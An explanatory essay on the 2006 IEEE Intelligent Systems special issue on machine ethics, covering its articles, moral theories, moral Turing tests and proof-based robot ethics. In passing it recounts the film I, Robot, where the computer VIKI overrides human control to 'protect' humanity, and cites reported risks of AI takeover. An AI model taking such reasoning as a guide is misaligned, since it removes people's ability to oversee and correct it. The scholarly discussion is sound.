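# The 2006 IEEE Intelligent Systems special issue on machine ethics

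## What was the special issue, and what did it start?

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles, or ways of making ethical decisions, so that the machines themselves consider ethics when choosing what to do. *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, an IEEE Computer Society magazine for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and engineers, devoted most of its July/August 2006 issue to the subject. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, edited the special issue. They wrote its two-page introduction and, with the computer scientist Chris Armen, the last of its eight articles.

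The contributors wrote about machines that were modest by later standards. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) discussed driverless trains, robot couriers in hospitals and a credit card company's computer that blocked Allen's card when he was almost 2,000 miles from home. James Hendler's column at the front of the issue was titled "Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go", and it took another ten years for a program to beat one of the world's best Go players.

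Anderson and Anderson (2006), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, defined machine ethics as the field concerned with how machines behave toward human users and other machines. The goal was a machine that follows an acceptable ethical principle or set of principles when choosing between courses of action. Computer ethics, the older field, deals with what people do with computers, and its usual topics are hacking, software property and privacy.

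The editors, Anderson and Anderson, later illustrated the difference in the 2011 volume *Machine Ethics* by describing a demonstration video of a robot that gives people reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her on how important the medicine is, while a relative watches over the internet. Part of the problem is a matter of ordinary computer ethics, since the woman may not know that anyone is watching. But the lecture is the robot's own behavior, and it treats a competent adult like a child.

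According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), the Andersons' later writings explicitly exclude from machine ethics the question of how people ought to treat machines. But the question is hard to exclude. Susan Leigh Anderson herself argued in the 2011 volume that a machine acting on moral principles needs to know whether it "counts" when it weighs everybody's interests, so somebody has to judge its moral standing first. She avoided this problem by beginning with programs that only advise people on how to treat other people.

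In their introduction to the 2006 issue, the editors wrote that ethics experts "continue to progress toward consensus concerning the right way to behave in ...", and that the task for machine ethics is to "codify these insights". This makes it sound as if philosophers supply the answers and programmers write them down. Allen and colleagues raised doubts in the same issue, pointing to considerable disagreement about moral matters. Engineers are good at well-specified tasks, they wrote, but nobody has a clear specification for moral behaviour, and the principles that philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all.

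The editors later made a weaker claim, which is much easier to defend. In 2011 Anderson and Anderson conceded that all-encompassing principles "may still be elusive" and relied instead on agreement about many particular dilemmas. They thought it unwise to build machines that act on their own where ethicists disagree. This limits the field to areas of life where the experts already agree.

### The three theories behind the articles

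The contributors drew on three moral theories, and each looks attractive to a programmer for a different reason.

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net happiness for all affected, with everybody counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its classic form, thought of it as moral arithmetic, and a simple program can do the sum:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), added up over everyone the act affects.

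If intensity runs from −2 to 2, an act with a 50% chance of giving one person strong relief (2) for four days adds 4 to the total. The program scores every possible act this way and picks the one with the highest total. Critics object that this can be an act that sacrifices one innocent person for the benefit of others.

Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a person may act only on a maxim (a personal rule of conduct) that they could will to be a universal law. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not borrow this way, so the maxim fails the test. Kant also expressed the imperative as a demand to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but only the universal-law version resembles a consistency check a computer might run.

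W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, argued in 1930 that we have several duties at once, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. For example, a promise to meet a friend gives way when a stranger needs an ambulance. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. People can use judgment, but a program needs a more definite rule, and the Andersons hoped that a machine could learn one from cases with agreed answers.

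### From Asimov to the 2005 symposium

The idea of building morality into a machine came from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robot stories, collected in *I, Robot* (1950), gave robots three laws in order of priority: a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. In many of the stories, the laws conflict or fail to work as intended, which makes them an odd model for real machines, but researchers kept returning to them.

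Little serious work on machine ethics was done before 2000. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote small programs that played games such as the prisoner's dilemma against one another, to find out which moral strategies succeed among self-interested players. James Gips, a computer scientist, surveyed the main ethical theories as possible designs for a robot in "Towards the Ethical Robot" (1995). In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", a paper about machines built to take moral considerations into account, whether or not they have minds. It also included a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to identify the machine.

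In 2002 Iva Smit chaired a workshop in Baden-Baden, Germany, on ethical decision making in humans and in AI, and Wendell Wallach co-chaired it in several later years. Allen and both Andersons took part. In the autumn of 2005 the Andersons and Armen chaired a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, for AAAI, the main American society for AI research. The organisers wrote in the published abstract that only human beings had done the ethical reasoning in all past work on technology and ethics. They wanted to change this for "at least some machines", and they suggested that the lack of an ethical dimension in autonomous machines might lie behind every fear of machine intelligence.

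The special issue was largely the printed outcome of that meeting. The technical report, FS-05-06, contains nineteen papers, and with the titles that AAAI (2005) lists it is easy to find the forerunners of seven of the eight articles:

- The philosopher James Moor wrote on the nature and importance of machine ethics. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, added the difficulty, and also merged two categories in his classification of ethical machines.
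- Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, had a paper on what AI can teach us about particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles.
- Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, drew lessons from two computational models of ethical reasoning.
- Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed to mechanise deontic logic, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.
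- Thomas Powers, a philosopher, contributed "Deontological Machine Ethics", the start of the article on Kant.
- Christopher Grau, also a philosopher, already had the joke about there being no "I" in "robot".
- The Andersons and Armen presented programs for two theories, utilitarianism and Ross's duties.

*Why Machine Ethics?* is the exception. Its three authors had brought a different paper to Arlington, on top-down and bottom-up ways of modelling human moral faculties. They published the journal version of that paper in 2008 in *Ethics and artificial agents*, a special issue of *AI & Society*.

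Several symposium papers, including the more sceptical and more speculative ones, have no counterpart in the magazine. The philosopher Steve Torrance had argued that only organic beings are genuinely sentient and that a full ethical agent must therefore be organic. David Calverley had written about the legal status of nonbiological machines. Without such papers, the field looked more practical and more confident in the special issue than it had at the symposium in Arlington.

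Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose paper the symposium had turned down, criticized its choice of methods in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He objected that every paper on implementation used logic except Guarini's, which trained a neural network, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Hibbard thought that ethics belongs in the rewards themselves, because an intelligent machine's learned model of the world is liable to override rules written in logic. He exaggerated how much the papers relied on logic, since McLaren's programs compared cases and another paper proposed to use statistics. But he was right about reinforcement learning, which no title in the report or the special issue mentions.

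### The eight articles

The page numbers here come from dblp's *IEEE Intelligent Systems, Volume 21, 2006*, part of an online bibliography of computer science.

| Authors | Article | Pages | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, Wallach and Smit | Why Machine Ethics? | 12–17 | Autonomous systems are coming anyway, so engineers should start building moral decision-making into them. |
| Moor | The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics | 18–21 | Machines can be ethical in several senses, and the one to work toward is a machine that reasons with ethical principles. |
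| Guarini | Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases | 22–28 | A neural network can sort moral cases without stated principles, but revising its judgments seems to need them. |
| McLaren | Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning: Challenges, Initial Steps, and Future Directions | 29–37 | Programs that compare cases can help people reason about ethics, but people should make the decisions. |
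| Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello | Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots | 38–44 | A robot should act only when it can prove in a formal logic that the act is permissible. |
| Powers | Prospects for a Kantian Machine | 46–51 | A machine could test its maxims for consistency, though every way of doing so meets difficulties. |
| Grau | There Is No "I" in "Robot": Robots and Utilitarianism | 52–55 | Utilitarianism may suit robots dealing with robots better than robots dealing with people. |
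| Anderson, Anderson and Armen | An Approach to Computing Ethics | 56–63 | A program can learn from ethicists' verdicts on cases how to settle conflicts between duties. |

The contributors differed in their aims and methods. The editors said the goal of the field was to let machines make ethical decisions, but McLaren was uncomfortable with letting them do so at all. Guarini and the Andersons both learned from cases but drew different things from them. Powers and Grau each examined a single theory and spent much of the article on its problems.

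### Books, journals and a Navy grant

The contributors kept publishing together for years. In 2007 the Andersons reported on the symposium in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. That December, *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) introduced the subject to readers of *AI Magazine*. They called the field "newly emerging", citing their own 2006 issue. As evidence that the field could succeed, they pointed to a program that had drawn an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments, "at least in a limited domain".

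Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in 2009 and advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents, although Danielson's book on the subject had come out seventeen years earlier. The literature was still small. As a rough measure, about 100 of the roughly 450 sources that Wallach and Allen cited addressed major questions of machine ethics, according to the Wikipedia entry *Machine ethics*.

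In 2009, three years after the special issue, the popular magazine *Philosophy Now* ran an issue on machine ethics with Wallach as guest editor. Moor, Powers, Torrance and the Andersons all wrote for it. In his editorial, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach listed five names then in use for the field: machine morality, machine ethics, friendly AI, artificial morality and roboethics. Even the special issue's contributors had not yet settled on one.

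The Andersons' 2011 volume from Cambridge University Press did more to establish the name. All eight groups of authors from 2006 are in it, some with reprinted or revised articles, and so is Gips. The Andersons also gave one part of the book to people who raised issues with the project, including Torrance, Calverley, and newcomers such as the computer scientist Drew McDermott and the philosopher Deborah Johnson. The book is more balanced than the magazine issue and is probably the better choice for a reader who wants only one of the two.

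Substantial funding came in 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research announced grants of $7.5 million over five years for university work on machine ethics. According to Rensselaer, the technical university in New York state where Bringsjord headed the cognitive science department, the Navy's programme officer was Paul Bello. Bello, who had co-written the 2006 logic article with Bringsjord, was therefore directing the research for the Navy while Bringsjord did part of it, in a team with Tufts and Brown universities under Matthias Scheutz of Tufts.

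The team planned to study what human moral competence consists of, express it in formal logic, build it into a robot's software, and then test whether people accept the robot's decisions and explanations. Its example was a robot medic carrying urgent medication to a field hospital. On the way, the robot meets a Marine with a fractured thigh bone who may bleed to death without traction, which will cause intense pain. Bringsjord thought people could not write a finite set of rules in advance to cover everything that might happen in a war, so the robot would have to do some of its moral reasoning on the spot. The project is only loosely linked to the special issue, because Bringsjord and Bello were already working together before the issue appeared.

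### Did the issue found the field?

Sources disagree about who started machine ethics. A biographical note on the podcast page *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* calls the couple "instrumental in establishing machine ethics as a bona fide field of study", citing the symposium and the special issue. *The History of AI Rights Research* quotes a scholar who credits a single paper by the Andersons' team. But *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) follows the roboticist Alan Winfield in crediting Allen and colleagues, who introduced the concept of the artificial moral agent and sorted approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop had already used the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987.

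A related movement, roboethics, started separately. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, chaired its first international symposium in Sanremo in 2004 and published a "roadmap" for it in 2006. Roboethics in Veruggio's sense is the ethics of designing, developing and using intelligent machines, so it is mainly about people's conduct, which the Andersons had left to others. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued, also in 2006, that a good robot ethics should cover the morality built into robots, the morality of the people who design and use them, and the way people treat robots, all together.

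In the special issue, the Andersons took a workshop literature that few engineers would have come across and put it in a magazine that engineers read, under one name and with one definition. To say that the issue founded machine ethics is too strong, because the questions, the name and the central concept all existed before 2006, and the group of authors had formed by 2005. But the issue was a valuable contribution, and later work still draws on the material. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of working systems, cites the symposium, and *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on criteria for artificial moral agents in the age of large language models, cites Moor's article.

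The fullest recent account of the field is *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They date the field's growth mainly to the last fifteen years, which would put it after the special issue, although one of the two works they cite for this is McLaren's from 2006. The approaches they describe differ in method and even in purpose. Some researchers want a machine to recognise what is unethical, some want it to choose the best option, and others want it to advise people or imitate them. They identify five open questions, nearly all of which Allen, Wallach and Smit had raised in 2006: how much moral autonomy a machine should have, what "ethical" means, who decides that, how to implement it, and how to check the result.

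The survey also shows which parts of the issue lasted. Zhong and colleagues use Moor's classification to state their aim of building machines that represent ethical principles and reason with them. In a July 2024 manuscript, they justify this aim by saying that machines cannot yet think in human-like ways to any substantial extent, a claim that has aged quickly. All three moral theories still have their own entries in the survey's classification, with seven example papers for act utilitarianism and four each for Kant's imperative and Ross's duties. Powers's article is not among the four for Kant. Reinforcement learning, whose absence Hibbard noted in 2005, now has its own branch.

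The same classification is relevant to the editors' remark about consensus. Among systems that learn from examples, Zhong and colleagues distinguish those that use experts' moral judgments from those that use surveys of the general public. They list three papers of the first kind and nine of the second. These are only examples, but they suggest that later researchers who wanted moral data mostly asked ordinary people rather than waiting for ethicists to agree.

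## What would make a machine ethical, and should anyone build one?

People often mean different things by "ethical machine." Moor began his 2006 article with two positions. Some people say that humans are machines and have ethics, so ethical machines obviously exist. Others say that ethics is only the expression of emotion, which machines cannot have. Moor then distinguished four possible meanings of the phrase.

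| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Does the machine's behaviour help or harm anyone? |
| Implicit ethical agent | A cash machine or an autopilot | Did the designers build good behaviour into it, usually for safety or security? |
| Explicit ethical agent | The robots in Asimov's stories | Does it apply general ethical principles to new situations, and find a reasonable answer when they conflict? |
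| Full ethical agent | A normal adult human | Does it also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something)? |

An ethical-impact agent may have nothing ethical in its design. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's 2009 restatement of the scheme, gives the example of robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which only have to ride but reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

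A cash machine pays out the right amount because its programmers made sure it would, so it behaves honestly without containing any principle of honesty. If a robber forces a customer to withdraw money, it pays out as usual. An explicit ethical agent would have a general principle about protecting people and could weigh it against the instruction to pay. Moor described such agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

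Behaviour alone cannot distinguish an explicit ethical agent from a full one, since a machine might act just like a person and still lack consciousness. Moor explained that many people draw a sharp line between the two. They may believe that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, or that no machine can ever become a full one. He thought machine ethics was possible in either case. In 2009 he pointed out that a chess program has no consciousness but plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well.

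Moor wanted researchers to work toward explicit ethical agents. He thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and might never exist, while implicit agents were "too little" for machines that were becoming more autonomous, such as armed drones operating near civilians. He also hoped programming an ethical theory would force philosophers to make it clearer. But he did not think a competent machine should always decide. A robot may be able to choose a good dinner for someone who would still rather choose it herself. But after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, a robot might distribute aid more fairly and efficiently than people did.

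In 2006 Moor named three obstacles: there was no agreed ethical theory, machine learning was too limited, and machines lacked the common sense to recognise harm in the real world. Three years later he called the lack of common sense "probably the most serious objection". The two technical obstacles have since shrunk a great deal, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can usually identify what would hurt somebody in an everyday situation. The philosophical obstacle remains, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) again gives the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory as the reason engineers cannot just program one in. Moor answered that people manage to act ethically without an algorithm that settles every case, so a robot could use whatever procedure they use.

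*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* calls his scheme "almost canonical", but also reports Beavers's complaint that it is anthropocentric. Beavers would count as a moral agent anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined", with a separate category for responsible moral agents. That definition already includes a working cash machine, so it gives engineers little help in deciding what to build next.

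### Where does a language model belong?

Companies now train language models on written principles, and such a model is hard to place in the scheme. If someone asks it whether to report a friend who often drives home drunk, it can identify the loyalty owed to the friend and the danger to other people, recommend something and explain why. Nobody programmed an answer to that question, so the model does much more than a cash machine. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) describes an explicit ethical agent as a machine that has general principles or will "at least act as if it had" them, and the model fits that description too.

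Asimov's robots consult their laws before they act. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers in a network, and the difficulty is that nobody can simply read off afterwards how the principles affected those numbers. In this respect, the model's ethics are built in, like a cash machine's honesty.

Moor accepted that a machine might acquire ethical knowledge through neural network training, and he wrote that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan also think that a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially an explicit agent, because it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. They expect some borderline cases.

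Recent authors disagree about how far the models' explanations reflect actual reasoning. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman (2025) asked models from eight companies about their ethical principles and gave them five classic moral dilemmas. The models mostly agreed, emphasising fairness and minimising harm, and could give detailed, coherent accounts of their apparent reasoning. However, such an account may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to these models, cites evidence of a systematic gap between the principles models state and the judgments they make. Models also adapted their moral justifications to the political identity suggested in the prompt, and their scores on one test of moral reasoning fell when researchers changed the language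 or the wording. The review attributes all this mainly to pattern matching and imitation.

Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may be much smaller in the models of 2026. But they suggest testing whether a model's stated principles still predict its behaviour when the wording, the language or the user's politics change, which is a better test than asking the model for its principles. A model counts as an explicit ethical agent for practical purposes if it usually passes this test, even if nobody can find the principle inside it, but not if it recites a principle and then ignores it. The same model may well follow its principles in some areas and ignore them in others, so it makes more sense to treat Moor's boundary as a scale. Czyszczoń (2025) has also reassessed how useful the four categories are for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

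### The case for artificial moral agents

Moor described what a machine could be. The argument that somebody needs to build one comes from Allen and colleagues, and it has three steps:

1. Autonomous systems are coming "whether we like it or not", and some of them will make decisions that affect people's lives.
2. Their designers cannot foresee everything these systems will do. Hundreds of engineers at different companies work on the parts, and possibly nobody understands how the whole will respond to a new situation.
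3. The designers therefore cannot settle every case beforehand, and the systems must be able to assess whether their own options are ethically acceptable.

Their main example was a driverless train with failed brakes approaching a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. The driverless trains of 2006 were "ethically oblivious" and would not have taken any of this into account. Ordinary product safety does not help much here. Nobody would blame the train, just as nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, but people on the track could still be killed.

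The last step of the argument is the weakest, because adding a moral component makes a complex system more complex, and engineers who cannot predict the system's behaviour may not be able to predict that component's either. Allen and colleagues partly recognised this problem. They wrote that an engineer might treat ethics as a set of extra constraints, some absolute and some that can give way to other goals. The result would be a "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. But the argument began with situations that designers do not predict, so a machine with bounded morality could fail when people need it most. Allen and colleagues wanted people to intervene more and rely less on autonomous systems if the limits of artificial moral agents turned out to be clear.

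The three disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, but thought that engineers could make machines "act as if they were moral agents" without settling that question. Some philosophers think this leaves out the most important part. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a 2026 article on virtue ethics, objects that a machine can behave just like a virtuous person without acting for the right reasons, because it does not experience situations. *Moral zombies* adds that engineers might never build an algorithm that fully matches a human moral agent even in behaviour.

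Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, described an intermediate view. Robots without consciousness might have duties toward people because they make important decisions, but no rights because nothing can hurt them. This seems the most useful view for an engineer. A pedestrian wants a self-driving car to stop, whether or not the car has experiences. Consciousness matters more when something goes wrong and people want someone to blame, but Formosa and Ryan mention one proposal for dealing with that, which is to make all users of self-driving cars pay a tax or insurance that covers the harm the cars do.

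Allen and colleagues were very confident that advanced robots would not "enslave or exterminate us, in the best traditions of science fiction", and called it a safe bet that the doomsday of the *Terminator* films would not arrive by 2029. Twenty years later, *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. It also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said we do not know how to keep superintelligence under control.

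### The Moral Turing Test

To tell whether someone had succeeded in building an artificial moral agent, Allen and colleagues wanted to test its conduct rather than its conversational skill. They therefore returned to the moral Turing test that Allen had proposed with Varner and Zinser in 2000. In the ordinary Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. In the moral version, the judge reads anonymous descriptions of what a machine and a human did, and the machine fails if the judge picks it out more often than chance.

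They conceded that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly and a machine indistinguishable from them would too. A machine could also fail the test by behaving noticeably better than people do. They therefore also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whether the human or the machine is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

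In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions of the test on GPT-4. They asked philosophy undergraduates and the model to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, were or were not wrong, and chose the best student answer for each act. A sample of 286 American adults then compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, the participants identified it more often than chance, possibly because its answers were too good. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one.

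Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave a larger set of 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, while others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. Another 153 people then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, earning a small payment for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it.

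Participants correctly distinguished human answers from those of davinci-002 64% of the time, and from those of the more advanced davinci-003 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced their guesses. In dilemmas like the footbridge, participants agreed with davinci-003 more than with the human answers. But across all the scenarios, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whoever had written them.

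Although the study came out in August 2026, its models are several generations old, and the percentages don't measure how current ones would do. Both experiments also have a design problem. Allen and colleagues wanted to move the test from conversation to action, but these participants judged pieces of writing and could use style as a clue, which is easy to change. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, and after five-minute conversations judges chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. A model with similar instructions might pass the moral version without any change in its ethics.

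Moor had preferred another method, partly because people disagree so much about ethics. He would ask a robot to justify its decisions and see whether its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. GPT-4 did well on a similar test, though it was compared only with undergraduates. But a persuasive justification can be wrong, and Aharoni and colleagues worried that people would accept harmful moral advice because it sounds good. These tests also don't measure how a machine behaves when it has the power to act.

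### The trouble with a utilitarian robot

Christopher Grau used the film *I, Robot* (2004) to ask whether anyone would want a robot that acts on Bentham's moral arithmetic. In the film, a central computer called VIKI concludes that humanity is on its way to destroying itself, reinterprets Asimov's law against harming a human being as a law about humanity as a whole, and sends robots to take control. In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (2009), a revised version of his 2006 article, Grau points out that the film gives no reason to think VIKI has calculated wrongly, even though viewers are supposed to want the robots to lose.

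One explanation is the usual objection that utilitarianism can justify sacrificing innocent people. A utilitarian doctor could kill a healthy, lonely patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this violates the patient's rights, and they would think the same if a robot did it.

The film's hero, detective Del Spooner, has a different complaint. A robot once saved him, rather than a young girl, from drowning because he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. A utilitarian could reply that the robot ignored how much each of them had to live for. Saving the girl would have been better if her survival would have brought more than about four times as much happiness as his (45 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1). But Grau thinks Spooner objects to the calculation itself.

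The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point with the example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to work out that morality permits him to prefer his wife, he has had "one thought too many". In what is known as the integrity objection, Williams argued that utilitarianism undermines people's integrity because it requires them to set aside the commitments that make them who they are whenever doing so would produce more good overall.

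Grau asks whether this objection still applies when the agent is a robot. A robot has no wife and no projects of its own unless its makers give it a self that needs them. Without such a self, it could follow utilitarianism and be a moral saint without sacrificing anything of its own. He argues that it may therefore be wrong to give a robot a self for which its own life can be meaningful or meaningless, and then require it to sacrifice everything it cares about. James Gips had rejected Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves", unsuitable for "our magnificent robots", but Grau would rather build robots without that kind of self.

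The argument does not fully answer the objection, since the wife in Williams's example presumably also minds how her husband thinks. But a rescue robot has no such relationship with the people in the water, so Grau is probably right about most robots. Formosa and Ryan reply more generally to arguments of this type. They say that babies can suffer, and that we take this as a reason to treat them well, not as a reason to have no children. Grau has a good answer to this, because a manufacturer, unlike a parent, may be able to choose a robot that has no self but does the same work. He admits that robots could develop in ways their makers did not intend, in which case the choice would not be entirely up to the makers.

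Grau concludes that even a robot without a self should not treat people as a utilitarian would. He agrees with John Rawls that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's suffering. This objection still applies when the robot has no self, because the person it harms still suffers. But robots that can feel and have no individual identity might reasonably treat one another as a utilitarian would, sacrificing one to save several.

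### Would safe machines be enough?

All of this assumes that there is some need for artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) attack that assumption most thoroughly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They point out that lawn mowers and lifts can hurt people, and that the solution has always been a guard, a sensor or a limit on where people use the machine, rather than moral reasoning. A machine can also work in a morally important situation without having a moral role. For example, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decision.

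They also answered the argument from unpredictability. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this is harmless because AlphaGo only plays Go. If a machine is unpredictable, its owners can restrict where it works. They also found it inconsistent to argue both that machines need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make the public trust them. They wanted a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills until somebody gave better reasons for building them.

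Some of the disagreement is about what "artificial moral agent" means. One reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) objects that van Wynsberghe and Robbins expect such an agent to resemble a human one. An engineer may only mean a machine that chooses between options within constraints that have some moral meaning.

Formosa and Ryan gave a more substantial reply. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but describe three situations in which safety is not enough:

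- A machine could prevent harm by acting. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for all the patients who need it.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medication.

Formosa and Ryan argue that in such cases a machine needs to make moral judgments if people cannot, for example because there is no time. Critics of an experiment in which a robot failed to save everyone from falling into a hole said the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan answer that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone.

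Their favourite example is less convincing. They imagine a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller group because this maximises happiness. They call the car an explicit ethical agent. The example shows that somebody has to make a moral choice, but not that the car does, because the programmers have already made it and the car only counts pedestrians. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept such a car as a machine with a controversial safety feature.

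General-purpose language models are a better example for Formosa and Ryan's side. Developers cannot confine these models to a narrow task such as playing Go, because people use them for almost everything. As Neuman notes, models already advise users, explain social conflicts and take part in decisions with ethical implications. A model that helps someone decide whether to tell a dying parent the truth needs to do more than avoid dangerous content, and refusing to answer also affects the person who asked.

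Widespread use also makes some of the objections more serious. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warned that people who leave moral decisions to machines could lose the ability to make them. Formosa and Ryan replied that this becomes a concern only if artificial moral agents are widespread and people hand over much of their moral work to them. That reply was more reassuring when such machines hardly existed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argued that calling a machine "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. They want companies to describe a machine as safe if they have only built it to be safe.

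## Can logic hold a machine to moral rules?

A company that sells a robot as ethical, or only as safe, should have evidence for that claim. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted the strongest kind of evidence. They proposed letting a robot act only if it can prove that the action is permissible under rules that people have chosen and written in a deontic logic. This is a logic of obligation and permission, and it lets a computer work out what follows from the rules. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in 2000 of robots with great power and no morals, and Bringsjord and colleagues thought engineers could prevent such robots from being built.

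Their method has five steps:

1. People choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues had no favourite theory, and would let a hospital use utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and stricter duties for mercy killing.
2. Logicians translate the code from English into formulas.
3. They add facts that have nothing to do with ethics. Some are general, such as the rules for "later than", and others are local, such as the hospital's floor plan.
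4. Before every significant action, the robot searches for a proof that the action is at least permissible.
5. If the software cannot settle the question, the robot stops and people decide, with the help of a program that lets them put queries to the theorem prover.

In short, the robot needs this result before it acts, where ⊢ means "proves":

code + general truths + local facts ⊢ the action is permissible

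Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next situation, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. They also wanted proofs in the step-by-step style that mathematicians use, so that human overseers could follow them. But some of the premises are facts about a hospital, which someone has to check by observation. If the robot mistakes one patient for another, it can act wrongly even when the proof is valid. Engineers would therefore still have to test the robot's sensors and stored facts.

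Stopping to ask people is a sensible precaution, but it can also do harm. A nursing robot that waits for a committee's decision in the middle of the night may leave its patient in pain.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues set their example in a hospital in 2020, where two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, but it could end the life support without authorisation so that five people on waiting lists get organs. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug, but it could delay the pain relief to save the hospital money.

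There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense but covers only R2, and O* extends it to R1.

| Code | R1 and life support | R2 and pain relief | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end it | No rule | No |
| O | No rule | Must not delay it | No |
| J* | Must end it | Must delay it | No |
| O* | Must not end it | Must not delay it | Yes |

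The two acts allow four outcomes, which Bringsjord and colleagues ranked from best to worst:

- Life support continues and the pain relief comes on time (+!!).
- Life support continues but the pain relief comes late (−).
- R1 ends life support and the pain relief comes on time (−!).
- R1 ends life support and the pain relief comes late (−!!).

They used these symbols instead of numbers so that nobody would think they were measuring utility. The software then supposes each code in turn and looks for a proof of the best outcome. Under O*, the proof is short:

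1. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the pain relief.
2. O* adds that R1 ought not to end life support.
3. The robots meet their obligations, so neither act happens.
4. When neither act happens, the outcome is the best one.

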